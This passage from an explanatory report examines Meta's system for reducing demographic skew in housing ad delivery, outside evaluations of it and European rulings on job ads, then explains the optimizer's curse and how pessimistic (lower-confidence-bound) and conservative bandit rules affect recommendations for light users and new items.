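Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in simulation and in a two-week live trial. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%.

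| Version | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

The live gains are smaller, which the engineers attribute to the extra infrastructure of a live system and to differences between simulated and real auctions. They report no effects on clicks or on advertisers' costs.

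They compare the task to a contextual bandit, because changing one bid doesn't affect which user comes next, so the best action is the one with the highest predicted reward. Unlike a bandit, this policy stays fixed while ads run and doesn't explore, so its results provide no evidence on whether better calibrated uncertainty would make delivery fairer. The system also corrects a gap whatever its cause, so a successful correction doesn't show whether the skew came from poor exploration, users' preferences or competition between advertisers.

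### Noisy measurements

Privacy noise matters most for ads with few impressions. Meta adds fresh noise to every batch, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of batches, while impressions grow in proportion to it. Meta has not published the amount of noise or the batch size. If each batch had 15 impressions and the noise in each group's count had a standard deviation of 5, the error in the measured share of women for an ad split about evenly between men and women would typically be about 5.3 percentage points after 300 impressions and 0.7 after 15,000.

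The network's input shows only whether a group is above or below its eligible share, not by how much. If women are 5 percentage points below their eligible share, the first measurement would wrongly show them above it about 17% of the time, and the system would push the ad further towards men. The second measurement would almost never make this error.

More impressions don't remove errors in estimated race. Suppose the method puts 20% of each of two equal-sized groups in the other group. If 66% of an ad's impressions go to one group, the measured share is 59.6%. The true variance from an even split is 16%, but the measured variance is 9.6%, so the ad passes because it is under the 10% threshold.

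### An outside test with real ads

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system by buying ads. The researchers ran each ad twice, once with the system turned on by declaring it a housing ad and once without that label. Because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, they used ads for six other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected the hair product ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad mainly to white men. They tested each ad for race and for sex with three different audiences, which gave 36 pairs of labeled and unlabeled ads.

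The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. Imana and colleagues therefore chose only Black voters in some regions and only white voters in others, so that they could infer race from region. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions.

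Without the housing label, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With the label, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without the label.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they used the average delivery of the ads with the housing label instead. This is partly circular, because those ads will tend to lie close to their own average. But a separate check supports the figures. The average was 42% Black and 45% male, and the voters whom Meta could match to accounts were about 43% Black and 45% male.

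Labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. With a fixed budget, these are largely two measures of the same effect. Meta's white paper had noted that adjusting bids doesn't necessarily change what advertisers pay, since the price also depends on competing ads. The published voting rule may help explain the loss of reach. If the two networks each vote independently to raise the bid for half of users, the second version raises it for a quarter and lowers it for the rest.

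Imana and colleagues attribute the higher cost to the Variance Reduction System, but the housing label could also raise costs in another way. According to the white paper, Meta has worked to remove information such as age and sex from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads. This could make predictions less accurate and raise costs even without any correction of the audience. The two ads in each pair also had different audiences, so they may have faced different competition.

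Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without publishing targets for them. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 60–65% without a label and 43–44% with the housing label. The variance stayed above 10% for both the job and credit labels. Since Meta says it removes the same kinds of information from the models for all three categories, the removal alone doesn't seem to explain the change in the housing audience. Comparing costs across the labels would help show how much of the price increase comes from the correction.

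### Three weaknesses in the settlement's terms

The targets count impressions instead of people. If the eligible shares are equal, an ad has zero variance when 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times. The eligible shares have a similar problem, because the settlement weights each user by the number of ads they saw in the past 30 days. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw twice as many ads, the eligible share for men is 67%. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring how many different people in each group an ad reaches.

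The correction can also equalize delivery by showing an ad to fewer people in every group, since the targets don't prevent the total from falling. In four of the six pairs for the hair product ad, the researchers found that the labelled ad reached fewer people in both groups being compared. They suggest requiring that the correction not reduce an ad's total impressions.

The third weakness is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally towards the targets, so Meta could meet them by correcting small ads and leaving large ones alone. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues analysed nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to miss the limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. At the 5% limit, 39% of ads can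 miss, and the largest 39% would account for 90% of impressions.

There is no evidence that Meta did this. The Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads, and Meta expected it to work better on large ads because they give it more batches to learn from and correct. Still, the published percentages can't rule out that Meta did this. Imana and colleagues propose separate targets for advertisers of different sizes.

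*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide based on the evaluation, adds that the system doesn't protect people who face discrimination because of a combination of characteristics. An ad shown only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers, can have zero variance for both race and sex, even though no Black men or white women see it.

An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months. It recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied with privacy noise already added. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs, so its reports could not have revealed the loss of reach.

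### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They divided the $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

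This shows that a more balanced audience can cost less than it did under Meta's system. But the researchers already knew each voter's race and sex from public records, while Meta's system has to work from behaviour and noisy totals. Advertisers usually lack such records, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them using its own estimates, and errors in those estimates would reduce the benefit. The researchers also acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. Each ad would need eight campaigns to cover two sexes and Meta's four racial categories, and more if age were added. Imana and colleagues report no response from Meta to their findings.

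### After the settlement's term

The settlement required Meta to run the system, meet the targets and submit reports only during its term, which ended on 27 June 2026. The parties could have asked the court to amend the agreement, but no extension seems to have been announced, so these duties have probably lapsed. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the Justice Department's promise not to bring a new lawsuit over the same matters was also limited to the term.

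Meta does not seem to have announced whether it still uses the system. In late August 2026, one of its help pages still gave separate advice on rejected housing ads, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies. This suggests that housing ads remain a special category, but Meta also restricts targeting in that category, so the help page doesn't show that Meta still corrects who sees the ads.

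### The Dutch ruling on job ads

European equality bodies have since examined Meta's job ads. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary used an ad algorithm that discriminated by sex, and that the subsidiary had failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. The institute did not find discrimination by age. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

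The main account here is an October 2026 interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* with Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the women's rights group that complained. The complaint relied on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid to advertise real job vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures. After about a week, Facebook had shown jobs such as electrician and mechanic mostly to men, and jobs such as teacher and hairdresser mostly to women.

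According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses sex, along with age, location and interests, to decide who sees which ad. Using sex this way could skew delivery with or without exploration. The tests recorded only who saw the ads, not what Meta's models predicted or how certain those predictions were. In late 2025 the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully and gave Meta three months to fix the problem.

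## Penalising uncertain recommendations for some users

A recommender can explore less for some users than for others. If engineers fear that a bad suggestion will drive a new user away, they can lower the scores of items whose estimated value is uncertain, which is the reverse of adding a UCB bonus. The statistical argument for this penalty starts from the optimizer's curse.

### The optimizer's curse

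A system that picks the item with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose 100 items all have a true click rate of 2%. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, which is about what 780 impressions per item would give. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

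2% + 2.5 × 0.5% = 3.25%.

The system predicts 3.25% but gets 2%. The gap grows with the number of candidate items. The highest estimate averages about 2.8% with ten and 3.6% with 1,000.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006 and simulated it for three options, using estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their first figures were too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimated value by 0.85 on average. When their true values are one unit apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the average shortfall is still 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 first published.

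In advertising, the inflated estimate feeds into bids. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) found that, without a correction for selection, a modern neural network's predictions were off by more than 3% on the ads it selected from a large real data set. Ordinary calibration doesn't remove this error, because the predictions can be right on average over all candidates and still be too high for the selected ads. A second model could re-estimate the selected ads, but it would double the computing needed to serve ads.

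Their remedy multiplies each score's distance from the average by λ, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between ads. The rest is noise, which they estimate by retraining the model several times. In the example of the 100 identical items, all the variance is noise, so λ is 0 and every estimate becomes 2%. If the true rates also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, λ would be 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.5²), or 0.39, and an estimate of 3.5% would become about 2.6%. The correction makes bids more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system still selects the same ads.

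The same effect inflates forecasts of a new policy's benefit when analysts use one model both to choose the policy and to estimate that benefit. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science* and found that all but two used this method.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

A lower confidence bound (LCB) rule ranks items by a cautious estimate. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives it as

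score = r̂ − b,

where r̂ is the item's average reward so far and b is a penalty that shrinks as the item collects data. With a penalty of 1.64 standard errors, the true rate of a given item lies above its score about 95% of the time. For the 100 identical items, this penalty lowers the winner's average score from 3.25% to 2.43%, which removes about two thirds of the overestimate. But it subtracts the same 0.82 points from every item, so the same item wins.

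Penalising uncertainty changes which item is recommended only when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose 50 established items have a true click rate of 2.5% and estimation errors of 0.1 percentage points, while 50 new items have a true rate of 2% and errors of 0.5 percentage points. The new items are worse, but one of them usually has the highest estimate because its click rate is overestimated by chance.

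| Ranking rule | How often a new item wins | Average true click rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 97% | 2.0% |
| Estimate minus 1.64 standard errors | 13% | 2.4% |

Collecting more data on the established items would not solve this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the system has observed a good option many times and a bad one only once. If their true rewards are 1 and 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the bad option has the higher estimated reward about 16% of the time, however often the system has observed the good one. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from each estimate cuts that to under 1%.

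An accurate prior would work even better. With a prior that correctly put the click rates of new items at about 2%, the system would pull their estimates down to that level and always choose an established item. When the prior is right, the posterior mean already corrects for the optimizer's curse, and a further penalty can only reduce the expected number of clicks. The LCB is useful when nobody trusts the prior, or when a bad recommendation hurts more than an equally good one helps.

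### Pessimistic reward models

Olivier Jeunen and Bart Goethals applied this idea to recommendation in 2021, and Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, developed it further. Their model uses ridge regression, as LinUCB does, but subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it:

score = xᵀθ̂ − α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The sign of the uncertainty term differs because the system learns from an old log, so it can't correct an overrated item's estimate by showing the item to users before it has to choose.

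They tested the method in RecoGym, a simulator of product recommendation. The training log came from an old system that mostly showed items the simulated user had viewed often, but sometimes chose items at random. They trained models on this log and measured how many clicks each one got from simulated users. Pessimistic models got significantly more clicks than models that ranked items by their ordinary estimates. The advantage was largest when the log contained little randomness, when there were few training examples, and when there were many items to choose from.

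The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern. A log with little randomness leaves some items almost untested, having few examples makes errors larger, and having more items makes it more likely that one will be overestimated by chance. The experiments are good evidence that pessimism helps a system make one round of choices from a biased log. They don't measure its main drawback, which is that it discourages exploration, because the models were not exploring to improve later recommendations.

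*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends the approach from single recommendations to ranked lists. It gives the same reason for caution, that a system learning offline has "only one shot".

### Different rules for light and heavy users

A 2026 study of livestream recommendation by Zou and co-authors combines pessimism and optimism in one system. It lowers the scores of uncertain items for people who use the service little, and raises them for people who use it a lot. A simple rule of this kind would subtract one standard deviation for light users and add one for heavy users. Suppose a familiar stream and a new one have these predicted chances of being watched:

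| Stream | Prediction | Standard deviation | Score for a light user | Score for a heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 1 point | 9% | 11% |
| New | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 12% |

The light user gets the familiar stream and the heavy user gets the new one, although the predictions for the two people are identical.

One argument for the split is that heavy users stay long enough to benefit from exploration. Suppose a person watches 10% of recommended streams of a familiar kind. For an unfamiliar kind, there is a 20% chance that they would watch 30% and an 80% chance that they would watch only 2%. The unfamiliar kind therefore averages 7.6%, and recommending it ten times loses about a quarter of a view. If those ten trials show which kind the person prefers, each later recommendation gains 0.04 views on average, which makes up the loss after six more recommendations. Someone who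 returns every day gains far more than the trials lose, but someone who leaves after a dozen recommendations doesn't recover the loss.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) similarly find that, for companies that start with old data and then learn from live use, an LCB rule suits a policy that will run only briefly. Their horizon is the life of the policy rather than a person's stay on a platform, but the trade-off is the same.

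The argument is weaker if people rarely use the service because its recommendations are poor. Those users have the most to gain from different recommendations, but a pessimistic rule keeps showing them the kind that hasn't worked.

The split also makes heavy users test new items for everybody, and what they like may not suit others. If 4% of heavy users and 10% of light users would watch a new stream, testing it on heavy users will produce a precise estimate of 4%. Unless the model distinguishes the two groups, it will rank the stream too low for light users, who are more likely to watch it.

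If a system has little data on a new user, its predictions for all items may be about equally uncertain, so subtracting a penalty for uncertainty hardly changes their order. The penalty then mainly lowers the ranking of new items rather than of items that suit the user poorly. A model's uncertainty may also fail to identify new users. On Google's short-video platform, it had practically no relationship with how active a user was, which is a reason to split users by their recorded activity instead.

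Results from two other companies suggest that treating light users separately can help, though neither system penalised uncertainty. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that targeting viewer segments at Twitch raised daily active viewers by a further 0.15% among newer and less engaged viewers. *CORAL* (2026) describes an AI agent that tunes how a video recommender divides the budget for finding candidates. One setting for everyone raised viewing sessions by 0.16% in a test with millions of users. Separate settings for each segment then raised sessions among new users with little data by 0.23%.

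To find out whether the penalty itself helps, a platform would need to test the penalty for light users and the bonus for heavy users separately, because any gain from the full rule over the old system could come entirely from the bonus. One group would get only the penalty, another only the bonus, a third both, and a fourth neither.

### Conservative bandits

Conservative bandits limit the total loss from exploration instead of penalising each uncertain item. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. If the existing system earns an average reward of μ₀ per round, the usual constraint is that after every round t,

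r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the expected rewards of the items shown. The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the baseline that the company is willing to lose. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) explains that a small α makes the system very cautious, while a larger one allows more exploration.

Suppose the baseline click rate is 2% and α is 5%. Each impression of a baseline item earns 0.02 clicks and the constraint requires 0.019, which leaves a surplus of 0.001. A new item might earn nothing, which would use up 0.019 of the surplus, so the system must show 19 baseline items for every such trial. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the accumulated surplus a "conservative budget".

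A common algorithm for this problem, CLUCB, combines optimism with pessimism in each round:

1. Find the item with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Add up the baseline reward already earned and the lowest plausible reward from all exploratory choices, including this one.
3. If the total meets the constraint, show the item.
4. Otherwise, show the baseline item.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) finds that CLUCB often shows the baseline for a very long time before it explores. A version given the true rewards had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, so most of the delay comes from cautious estimates rather than the constraint itself.

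The constraint usually applies to expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to observed rewards, but assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward. Clicks vary from one impression to the next. At a 2% click rate, the first impression gets no click 98% of the time, which would immediately put the total reward below the limit even if the system had shown a baseline item.

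### What the constraint permits for one person

Like regret, the constraint applies only to the total, so it protects the platform's average but not individual users. Over a million impressions with a 2% baseline and an α of 5%, the system may lose 1,000 expected clicks, which is how many it would lose by using 50,000 impressions to show items that nobody wants. It could show one such item to each of 50,000 people, or 100 to each of 500 people. Both satisfy the constraint, provided the system has first built up enough surplus on other users.

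A platform could instead apply the constraint to each person's own history. With the same figures, someone who sees 10 recommendations would get no trials of items that might earn nothing, someone who sees 100 would get up to five, and someone who sees 1,000 would get up to 50. This resembles the split between light and heavy users, but exploration increases gradually with activity and no engineer has to choose a cut-off. The constraint still limits only the expected loss, so an unlucky person could lose more.

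*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline. In the example, no item with a click rate below 1.9% could appear, even once. This would prevent anyone's feed from filling up with bad experiments, but the system could not try a new item until it had learned from similar items that the new one was good enough.

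### New creators and little-known users

Pessimism makes the feedback loop worse for underrated items. In the earlier example with 50 established items, suppose one new item has a true click rate of 3%, the highest of all. With a penalty of 1.64 standard errors, it outscores all the established items only about 22% of the time. Otherwise the system doesn't show it, so the penalty never shrinks.

Evidence from YouTube Music suggests that the penalty would fall mostly on new releases. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) compares ways of promoting new and unfamiliar music on the service, two of which use a neural network's estimate of its uncertainty about each item. That uncertainty was concentrated on items with no history, most of them new releases. Adding a bonus for uncertainty when ranking songs increased engagement with new releases the most, both after one day and after seven, without reducing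 engagement with the home page. Giving uncertain items more weight in training also helped new releases on the first day, but reduced engagement with the home page. The success of the bonus suggests that a penalty based on the same estimate would cause listeners to miss music they enjoy. The results don't show whether that holds for light users.

For a user with little history, the penalty also narrows what the system offers. Suppose a new listener has played nine pop songs and one jazz song, while a long-standing listener has played 90 pop songs and 10 jazz songs. With a uniform prior, the average estimate of jazz's share of their choices is 17% for the new listener and 11% for the long-standing one. The lower limits, which the true share exceeds with 95% probability, are about 3% and 6% respectively. The new listener probably has the greater interest in jazz but gets the lower score for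 it. If the system mixed songs in proportion to the lower limits for each genre, the new listener would hear about 19 pop songs for every jazz song, compared with five if it used the average estimates.

Asking people what they like would avoid some of this. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) suggests that when a user's five top-ranked items all have a low predicted chance of appealing to them, the system should request more feedback instead of showing the items. A low predicted chance can also mean that the system already has good information about the user's tastes but no suitable items, in which case more questions won't help.

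### Errors in the penalty

An LCB rule needs calibrated uncertainty as much as a UCB rule does. In the example with 50 new and 50 established items, suppose the system estimates the errors for the new items at 0.25 points when they are really 0.5. A new item is then chosen about 73% of the time instead of 13%, and the chosen item's average click rate falls from 2.4% to 2.1%. If the system overestimates the errors instead, good new items are even less likely to appear.

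Recalibration can't check items that the system doesn't show, and a pessimistic system withholds the items with the most uncertain predictions. If users are split by activity, data from heavy users would fill some of this gap, but wouldn't establish whether the ranges are right for light users, whom the penalty is supposed to protect. A small random sample of impressions for light users would test this, but some of them would see the uncertain items.

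### Harm and the engagement baseline

All these rules reduce only the risk of losing clicks or views. Once the misleading diet pill ad from the first section had a long record, an LCB rule would rank it above a new, honest ad, because there would be little uncertainty about its high click rate.

A conservative bandit could even delay the removal of such an ad. Suppose the diet pill ad is the baseline and the platform wants to replace it with a harmless ad that has a known click rate of 2%. Each impression of the harmless ad counts as a loss of half the expected clicks, so an α of 5% allows it in only 10% of impressions.

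A platform that also recorded harm would need to use an upper bound on its rate, because harm may be more common than the data suggest. If an ad has had n impressions and no justified complaints, the 95% upper limit on its complaint rate is about 3/n. The platform would therefore need about 3,000 impressions without a complaint to conclude that the rate is below one in 1,000. The rate of harm could still be higher, because people who are harmed often don't complain. Human reviewers could stop some harmful ads before anyone sees them, for example by recognising a false medical claim.
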